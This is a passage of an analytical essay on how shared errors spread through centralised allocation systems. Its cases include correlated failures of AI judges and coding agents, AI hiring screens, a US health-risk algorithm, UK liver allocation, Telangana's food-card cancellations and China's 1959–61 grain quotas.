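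The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, a model that anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. But the frontier judges were more accurate, so a customer who switched to open-weight judges to get different errors would also have got more errors. The pattern is less clear on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy. A group of GPT, Claude and Grok judges was still more correlated than the open-weight judges there, but the Gemini group's correlation was close to that of the open-weight judges (0.32 against 0.29). The experiment does not identify the cause.

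The average correlation between pairs of models can also hide how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 hard questions, or 3.3% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 5.4%), and on 6 of 200 questions in a second set. Neither voting among the 15 nor sending each question to the most suitable model can get those questions right. The average pairwise correlation implies a much lower rate of all 15 failing together. Similarly, in the district example, two arrangements with the same r of 0.2 had expected losses of 14 and 28. Some of the questions that every model got wrong may have a wrong answer key, and with so few of these questions, that could change the estimate noticeably.

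### Programs written by 48 coding agents

Engineers have long tried to exploit differences between programs' errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the majority of the versions decides the output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

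Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and gave each one the original specification. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a 200-case screening and were then tested on the million random inputs. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these results reflect current systems much better than the leaderboard data does.

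Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, but at least two versions failed together on 429 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number would have been 115. This comparison understates the clustering, because about 85 of the 115 come from a single very poor version. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so some of its failures would have coincided with those of other versions by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

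Most of these failures have the same origin. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions instead worked out the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a far smaller one would contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several of the tools made this mistake. (Every program from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, that passed the screening was free of failures.)

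Using different tools to produce the two versions made their failures somewhat less correlated. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs produced by one tool and 55% of pairs produced by two. The share of pairs whose failures were not positively correlated rose from 12% with one tool to 32% with two.

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible trios of versions, taking a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio. If the versions had failed independently, a trio would have averaged about 0.3 failures. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very poor version. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures, so the vote removed about a quarter of the failures of an ordinary version.

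Sixty-eight per cent of trios never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each, as expected if two of the three members had made the circle mistake. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, while the worst single version failed on 10,469. Voting therefore protected well against one bad supplier, but hardly at all against a mistake that two of the three shared.

The experiment used one specification and ran each configuration once, so another run would give different counts. A few of the recorded failures also come from a passage about angles that a programmer can reasonably read in two ways. The counts are therefore a limited measure of the agents' skill, but such ambiguity would be a hazard in allocation. If a ministry gives two contractors the same unclear rule, they may well build systems with the same error.

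### Hiring, simulated and real

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Twenty language models scored 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20 models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

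Separate models removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but a good deal remained. Some of what remained may be justified, since 20 careful and fully independent recruiters would all turn down someone who plainly could not do the job, whereas firms that rank at random ignore the CV. The gap between 0.3% and 20% therefore includes both shared mistakes and shared correct judgments.

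The results also change when jobs are limited, as Hedden and Raghavan's objection suggests. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants. When all the firms shared a single model, the hired applicants got the firms they liked best, as Peng and Garg had predicted. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used one of five recent models from five different companies. The recent models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, and accuracy mattered more for the average hire.

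There is one large dataset on real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which employers were then unlikely to look at.

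No position recommended 10% of the people who applied to four positions, or 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants and decided independently, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate. That baseline is probably somewhat higher, but the observed rates exceed it for every number of applications.

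For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that did not share a single vendor.

| Applications per person | One vendor: rejected everywhere | One vendor: rough independent baseline | No single vendor: rejected everywhere | No single vendor: independent baseline |
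|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The rejection rates in the two datasets are not comparable, because Kline and colleagues counted calls from employers, which are rarer than pymetrics recommendations. The useful comparison is between each observed rate and its baseline, the rate that independent decisions would produce. Without a single vendor, the observed rates were close to the baseline, and the differences in the table could be due to chance. With one vendor, they were several times higher than the baseline, and at ten applications more than a hundred times higher, though that baseline is rough. The last figure also rests on few people, as only 522 applied to exactly ten positions and about 20 of them were rejected from all ten.

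Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests from this contrast that people may be shut out more often as one vendor comes to dominate an industry. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and someone who suits none of the jobs would be rejected everywhere even by separate vendors. Bommasani and colleagues have no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't distinguish such rejections from shared mistakes. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. She advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the screening and see how they do, which would show whether the algorithm had been right about them.

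If some of the rejections were mistakes, their shared cause may have been reused test data rather than a shared model. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few people encountered the same model at different companies. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad afternoon's result counted in every application that person made for most of a year, whichever model scored it. In the flour example, the equivalent would be separate forecasts that all use one faulty sales file.

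The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through almost 500 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. The models therefore differed, and people could escape their shared errors by applying widely enough. Applicants had to apply for 25 jobs similar to those they had originally applied for to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

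Another shared error was visible only in the figures for individual positions. Across all positions combined, the recommendation rates of racial groups were close enough to pass the usual American test, under which each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

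### Forecasts of world events

Forecasting demand is more like forecasting events than answering exam questions, because nobody knows the right answer when the decision has to be made. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

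Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise", but the measure can't support that. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, and that alone makes errors correlate. If half the questions end in yes and two people independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, their errors will correlate at 0.75. Spiro compares 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from an earlier study, but the comparison is fair only if that study measured errors in the same way.

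The correlation shows that averaging the three models would remove little error. Spiro estimates that together they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the variance formula gives 1.2. But most of the error left after averaging could come from events that were hard for anyone to predict. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

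Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast a few months later. The community had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, it had closed only about 2% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with anything up to about 7%. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters whose combined predictions were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. People with no forecast of their own, such as a shop manager,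 might well copy them.

Spiro suggests that the influence may have run in the opposite direction, with the models learning their biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases by topic already correlated with the models' at 0.87, and both overestimated technology questions by about 25 points. This explanation is a hypothesis at best, because the data from that period cover only five topics and 16 technology questions. If it is right, a human fallback would share some of the errors it is supposed to catch.

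### What a second supplier buys

None of these studies measures a resource allocator. The pymetrics data come closest because they cover models in real use whose decisions affected people, but the models did not decide how much to produce or where to send goods. Allocators in one country would probably work from the same sales records and weather reports, which could make their errors more alike than those of models answering exam questions.

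The RewardBench correlations can still illustrate how much a second supplier might help. If two suppliers are each wrong in 5% of seasons and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong in the same season with probability 0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95.

| Correlation between the suppliers' errors | Seasons in which both are wrong | Share of the first supplier's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
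| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.07 (frontier and open-weight) | 0.6% | 88% |
| 0.42 (two frontier providers) | 2.2% | 55% |
| 1 (the same model twice) | 5% | 0% |

Adding a second frontier supplier would more than halve the number of seasons in which every supplier fails. That is worthwhile, although a supplier whose failures were independent of the first's would cut the number by 95%. The table shows a much larger benefit from a supplier of a different kind, but only on the assumption that it is equally accurate, and the open-weight judges on RewardBench were less accurate.

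The second supplier helps only if someone acts when the two forecasts disagree. With two frontier providers, the forecasts would disagree on about 55% of the first supplier's errors, and on a few more where both are wrong in different ways. For the rest, both forecasts would be wrong in the same way, and head office would have to learn about the shortage from the shops.

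## How a wrong rule goes unnoticed

Sales figures don't show shortages, so head office can't learn of one from shops that report only their sales. An allocator can therefore test its rule against its own records every month and keep finding it accurate while people go without.

The error often comes from the choice of target, the quantity that developers train an algorithm to predict. Allocators care about things like hunger or illness, which are hard to record, so developers pick a proxy that is already in a database. Any gap between the proxy and what the allocator cares about then affects every case the algorithm handles. More training data won't close the gap, since it only makes the algorithm better at predicting the proxy.

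### Spending in place of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The study used the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and bills.

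The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict what their care would cost the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who could decide to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The scores did not reflect this difference because the hospital and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care found in earlier research, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors.

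The algorithm looked fair when judged on how well it predicted costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries had run much the same check on ten widely used algorithms, including this one, testing how accurately they predicted costs. A hospital that distrusted its supplier and switched to a competitor could easily have bought an algorithm with the same error.

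To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran an idealised simulation. They replaced the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a more realistic test, they used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted.

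| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other columns vary much less, so a buyer who looked only at general accuracy could have found all three algorithms acceptable.

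The doctors who reviewed the referrals seem to have corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random from the same score bands, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band. The last two figures come from simulations, which leave out things a doctor might know and a database might not include.

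### Results that nobody sees

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because the hospital went on treating and testing people it had left out of the programme. Many systems record nothing further about the people they refuse. A bank that lends to someone finds out whether she repays, but if it turns her down, it never learns whether she would have. This is called the selective labels problem, in which the allocator's decisions determine which outcomes appear in its data.

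Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, a success rate of 95%. The bank's records would look the same whether 40 or 350 of the 400 applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly rates everyone from one town as a bad risk, nobody there gets a loan, so there are no repayments to reveal the error, and retraining doesn't correct it. Similarly, employers never saw the work of applicants whom pymetrics' models rejected everywhere, so they can't tell whether those rejections were mistakes. Random checks of refused cases can supply the missing evidence, at some cost.

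Allocations can also change outcomes. In performative prediction, acting on a prediction alters the data later used to judge it. For example, suppose a shop sells bread, which doesn't keep, and customers want 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the other half. The shop starts by ordering 100 a day, and from then on head office sets the order at the average of recent sales.

| Period | Daily order | Average sales | Average gap between order and sales | Average unmet demand |
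|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| Third | 85 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| In the long run | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

On busy days the shop sells out, so its records never show demand for more bread than it ordered. Each retraining lowers the order, and the forecast seems to improve as the shortage gets worse. Eventually the forecast is perfect by head office's measure, although a third of customers leave without bread on busy days.

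Let D(θ) be the data that appear when an allocator uses rule θ. The rule is performatively stable if no other rule would fit D(θ) better, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. In the bakery example, an order of 80 loaves is stable. A stable rule fits the conditions it has produced, but another rule might have produced better ones. Nobody in the bakery example lies, whereas in China's famine of 1959–61 officials also falsified harvest reports.

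The opposite distortion is also possible. If a care programme keeps its patients healthy, a correct prediction that they would become very ill without it will look like a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use patients' later health to judge the scores.

### Who gets a liver

A transplant service faces selective labels whichever way it decides, because it can observe how long a patient lives with a new liver or without one, but not both. Any estimate of how much a patient would gain from a transplant has to come from other people's records.

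Until 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. On 20 March 2018 it introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who had died through brain death. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the most urgent patients and a few special groups still come first. For patients on the ordinary waiting list, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that a patient's score changes with each liver because it also depends on the donor. The patient with the highest score in the country gets the offer, but doctors can still decide that the organ is unsuitable.

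The inputs are 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*. They feed two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built from the national transplant registry. One estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other how long she would survive after a transplant. The score is based on the difference:

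benefit = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival without it.

When the scheme began, there was little long-term data, so the calculation follows patients for only five years after a transplant. The liver-disease charity PSC Support objects that this underestimates the benefit for younger people, in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). Two invented patients show how:

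| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without one | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Benefit within five years | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 32 | 10 |

The older patient ranks first, though the younger one would gain three times as many years. The five-year limit excludes most of the years a young person could gain, while the risk of dying soon without a transplant, which tends to be higher for older people, counts in full. If the waiting-list model also gives age a lot of weight, a young patient may still rank lower even after becoming sicker. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to receive a transplant, however ill they are.

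The score has also put some people with liver cancer at a disadvantage, plausibly because of selective labels. Surgeons generally list cancer patients only while their tumours are small and may remove them if the tumours grow, so the deaths that follow happen off the list. A model fitted to survival on the list could easily underestimate these patients' risk of dying if they wait for a transplant.

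The scheme has had benefits. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, a rule based on benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life than the alternatives. After the launch, short-term mortality on the list fell and death rates became equal across the age range, while more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the score, because NHS Blood and Transplant began matching patients nationally on the same day.

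Whether the age effect is an error therefore depends partly on the aim. Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths on the waiting list could defend it, but a five-year limit doesn't fit the aim of saving as many years of life as possible. Younger patients had waited longer even before 2018. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, obtained by the BBC, that put their average wait at 156 days more than that of patients over 60. A low score for a young patient who is about to die is harder to defend under either aim.

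Finding and fixing this took a long time, though a group of liver doctors monitored the scheme throughout. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022 (*NLOS 90 month monitoring report*). On 18 March 2023, two days before the scheme's fifth anniversary, Attia, Rowe and colleagues set out their concerns in the *Lancet* (*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). In 2025, the British Liver Trust was collecting patients' views for a formal review (*Your voice matters*).

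The review committee has since finished. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* lists Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* article, as one of two people leading the implementation. Statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement the changes in late 2025, according to its *Summary from SCR* (2025). The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 lists two changes, neither of which concerns how the score treats age. One is to the number of livers a centre may accept at once, and the other is to the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients.

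Part of the delay may have arisen because no single offer looks wrong. Each time a young patient misses out on a liver, someone else has a higher score, and nobody has decided to refuse the young patient. The overall death rate was also improving, which gave the people watching it little reason to suspect the score.

### Telangana's cancelled food cards

India's food-security law entitles about two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain. To qualify for a food card in Telangana, a southern state with more than 30 million people, a family must have an income below a set limit, own no car or business, and have no member in a regular job. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 the state began giving them verdicts from Samagra Vedika, a system from the company Posidex that searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible.

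The system first has to work out which records belong to the same person. All the databases include names and addresses, but clerks spell and abbreviate them differently, and only some databases include dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual method, entity resolution, in three steps. The software cleans the records and groups those that might match, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then scores how similar the records in each pair are. Finally, it combines the pairs it treats as matches into one profile per person.

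The software's errors depend on its threshold for how similar two records must be to count as a match. A low threshold leads it to list people as owners of cars that belong to somebody else, while a high one leads it to miss real car owners. Neither the state nor Posidex has published the threshold, but Amnesty International notes that the state's own presentation of the system put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later.

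The state has said that the software assigns a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how many applicants are ineligible. Suppose 1,000 families apply and 100 are ineligible. If the software catches 95 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, it refuses 140 families, and 45 of them, nearly a third, were entitled to food.

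Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016 and applied to renew it. Officials rejected the application in 2021 because the system had mistaken her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, for a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. After she traced the car's real owner, officials accepted that the match was wrong, but then refused her because of her family's income, even though it was below the limit.

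The state cancelled 1,861,171 cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some families learned of it only at the ration shop. In The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*, a man describes how the shop's machine failed to recognise the fingerprints of anyone in his family. Samagra Vedika can't be responsible for all the cancellations, since they began two years before the state introduced it. The state told the High Court that most of the cards were "bogus" or "duplicate", after it had compared them with Aadhaar, India's biometric identity register. (The total itself is uncertain. Deccan Chronicle's *SM messages spark e-KYC panic* cites records of only 411,306 cancellations since the state was formed.)

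At first the government counted every cancelled card as a fraud it had stopped and reported the savings, so wrongful cancellations looked like successes. The activist S. Q. Masood took the matter to court, and on 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field.

By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for a check. Officials had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. At the state's recent average of about 3.2 people per card, the approved applications would cover around 50,000 people.

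The 7.5% figure is a share of processed applications, so it doesn't support the investigation's conclusion that at least 7.5% of the cancelled cards were cancelled wrongly. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all cancelled cards could be lower. It could also be higher, because some families may never have heard about the checks, and Bee's experience shows that a second refusal doesn't prove the first one was right. A random sample of cancelled cards would have given a better estimate than either side's figures.

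Jayesh Ranjan, the official in charge of the state's IT department, told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*) that the system filters out spurious applications with up to 95% efficiency, compared with 84% before. He has also said that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which is a fair objection, because nobody had counted the families those officials turned away. But his figures cover only fraud, and a system that catches more fraud may also refuse more eligible families.

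### What a month of delay costs

The harm from an undetected error grows with the time it takes to find it:

harm = wrong decisions per month × months to detection × harm per decision.

Suppose one rule covers 100 districts and wrongly cancels ten food cards a month in each, costing the family 5,000 rupees each time. Suppose instead that each district writes its own rule and 20 of them make an equally bad mistake.

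| Arrangement | Wrong cancellations per month | Months to detection | Cards wrongly cancelled | Harm in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, found quickly | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 30 million |
| One rule, found slowly | 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 300 million |
| Separate rules, 20 of them faulty | 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 40 million |

The single rule is wrong everywhere, but it does less harm than the separate ones if someone finds the mistake within eight months. Someone might find it quickly, because a thousand similar complaints a month are easier to notice than ten. But under separate rules, an inspector can see that one district cancels far more cards than its neighbours and ask why. A single rule removes that comparison because all the districts look alike.

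A cancelled card does more harm the longer it stays cancelled, but the formula also assumes that each wrong decision does a fixed amount of harm. If families get their cards back only when someone discovers the error, the average family waits half the detection time, and the total harm grows with the square of the detection time. In the example, detection after six months leads to 18,000 card-months without food aid, and detection after 60 months leads to 1.8 million.

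Detecting a wrong rule doesn't end the harm. NHS Blood and Transplant was still working on changes more than two years after the *Lancet* article. In July 2026, two campaign groups were still asking Telangana to carry out the Supreme Court's order, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). A family left without a card goes on being harmed until the error is corrected.

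### One rule can have one correction

Centralisation does have an advantage here, which the American case shows best. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

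That was a test, and the paper describes the wider rollout as a goal. Still, an equivalent is hard to imagine for thousands of doctors who each slightly underestimate how ill their Black patients are, because someone would have to find the bias in each practice and persuade each doctor to change. Critics can also examine an explicit score directly. Before 2018, a young patient who waited too long for a liver would have had to question the judgment of a particular centre, and a finding against that centre would have changed nothing at the others.

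But this advantage depends on access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health. They describe such access as rare, because companies usually keep these systems secret. Without the health records, they could have compared only costs, which showed almost no bias.

Amnesty International tried throughout 2023 to audit Samagra Vedika but failed. The state had refused journalists' requests for the source code on the grounds that Posidex had rights over it. Researchers then planned to send invented records through EntityMatch, the general-purpose product on which the system is based, but this was too expensive. Even a successful test would have left out Telangana's own data and settings. Telangana used a single rule, so one correction could in principle have fixed it for the whole state, but outsiders couldn't examine it, and the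 state was counting the rule's mistakes as savings.

The remaining way to catch errors was through complaints from people who had lost their cards, but the officials who heard them often sided with the system. The state now plans a "unified card" holding each resident's complete welfare profile. According to the two campaign groups, the chief minister's instructions call for AI-based profiling and an end to "human interface" in welfare delivery.

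## China's grain procurement and the famine of 1959–61

In 1959 Chinese farmers harvested about 15% less grain than in 1958, but the government collected more from them. People starved in villages across most of the country. The famine is a clear case of one allocation rule failing across a whole country, although human planners ran the system without computers.

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. *The Political Economy of China's Great Leap Famine* (Kung, 2022) puts it at about 30 million, or 5% of the population. Researchers usually count deaths above the normal rate, so the total depends on which records they trust and which years they treat as normal. The subject is also still political. The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014) describes articles in Communist Party journals that questioned whether there had been a massive famine.

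### Quotas set before the harvest

From 1953 the state was the only legal buyer and seller of grain. In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. By then farmers worked in collectives. They had lost their private plots, could no longer store grain at home, and ate in communal kitchens supplied from the collective's store. The government also stopped them from moving elsewhere.

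*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) examines the procurement rule. At the start of each year, the government estimated how much grain a place would produce, subtracted what its people needed for food and seed, and set the remainder as the quota. Beijing divided the total among provinces, which divided their shares among prefectures, and so on down. After the autumn harvest, the collectives delivered the quota, even if that left them too little to eat. The grain went to cities, exports and reserves.

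Grain quotas were usually based on output from at least two years earlier, because officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest. A committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions, and Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six a year.

Communal kitchens made shortages harder to see coming. A family that stores its own grain can see it running low and eat less. Survivors remember the kitchens serving large quantities of food and then suddenly running out.

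### More deaths where more food grew

Meng and colleagues calculate that, after procurement in 1959, the countryside as a whole still had enough grain to survive. The remaining harvest provided rural people with an average of 2,329 calories a day. They estimate that, given the number of children and old people, the rural population needed an average of 804 calories a day to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest to push the countryside below the survival level, but the recorded figure is 24%. Even if the records are badly wrong, millions of people could starve only if the remaining grain was very unevenly distributed.

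In ordinary years, a province's death rate had no clear relation to its grain production per head, but during the famine, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more per head. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so for this comparison Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using a formula fitted to years outside the Great Leap. They also checked 511 counties by counting survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born around the famine.

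An invented example with two districts shows how the quota could produce this pattern. Each district needs 100 units of grain, and both harvest 20% less than expected.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 120 | 200 |
| Quota (expected harvest minus 100) | 20 | 100 |
| Actual harvest | 96 | 160 |
| Grain left after the quota | 76 | 60 |

District B harvested far more grain than District A but went hungrier. Together they harvested 256 units and needed 200, so there was enough for both. If officials had waited for the harvest before setting quotas, they could have moved four units from B to A and still taken 56 for the cities.

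The quota is the expected harvest minus the district's need, so

grain left = need − (expected harvest − actual harvest).

The term in brackets is the production gap. The quota takes a productive district's whole expected surplus, which leaves nothing to absorb a shortfall. The same percentage fall in harvest also produces a larger gap where the expected harvest was larger. A poor district that expected exactly 100 units would owe nothing and keep 80, more than either A or B.

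Meng and colleagues' own example includes a city that grows nothing. The city receives 134 units in good years and bad, so the farming regions bear the whole loss. In a bad year, the more productive region again keeps less than the other, 94 units compared with 107, although total output would cover everyone's needs.

To estimate how many deaths the rule caused, they calculated the gap between each province's expected and actual harvests from 1954 to 1964. Death rates were about the same wherever the harvest met or exceeded expectations, and generally rose with the size of the shortfall. With no gap anywhere, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per 1,000 people, close to the 10.7 recorded just before the famine. They attribute 32% to 43% of the famine's excess deaths to the inflexible quotas.

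They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it can't distinguish the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late. The main sample of 19 provinces also excludes Sichuan, the most populous province and one of the worst hit. Including Sichuan might well strengthen the pattern, because it produced a lot of grain per head, but it is a large omission from an estimate of a national death toll.

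### Harvests on paper

Many of the reports that reached Beijing in 1958 were false rather than merely late, and the officials who sent them had good reason to keep lying.

The competition to report record harvests began that June, when a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, Guangdong had reported a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the output that 22 provinces reported for the year with later corrected figures, and finds that all of them exaggerated. Shandong reported about four times its real output and Sichuan about twice. Jilin, the most accurate, overstated its output by 13%.

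Leaders in Beijing knew the reports were inflated but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture discounted them and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, with a guaranteed minimum of 375 million. The real figure was about 200 million. Expecting a glut, Mao proposed planting less grain, and the sown area fell by about a tenth in 1959.

Officials who questioned the Leap or its reported successes risked losing their posts. Mao's side removed Henan's leader, Pan Fusheng, for his caution about the new policies. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap and the false reporting at a party meeting in Lushan, and Mao had him purged. An earlier purge had sent many statisticians away for re-education. The head of the National Bureau of Statistics advised provincial directors to report whatever figures pleased their leaders, but to keep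 the real ones in case Beijing asked for them.

There is some evidence of how far up the government accurate information about the famine reached. Fan and colleagues compare the amount of grain that left each province, which Beijing controlled, with the amount of procured grain sold back to the province's villages, which provincial officials controlled from 1958. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse famine sold more grain back, which suggests that their officials knew about the famine. Transfers out of those provinces did not fall in response to the famine until 1961.

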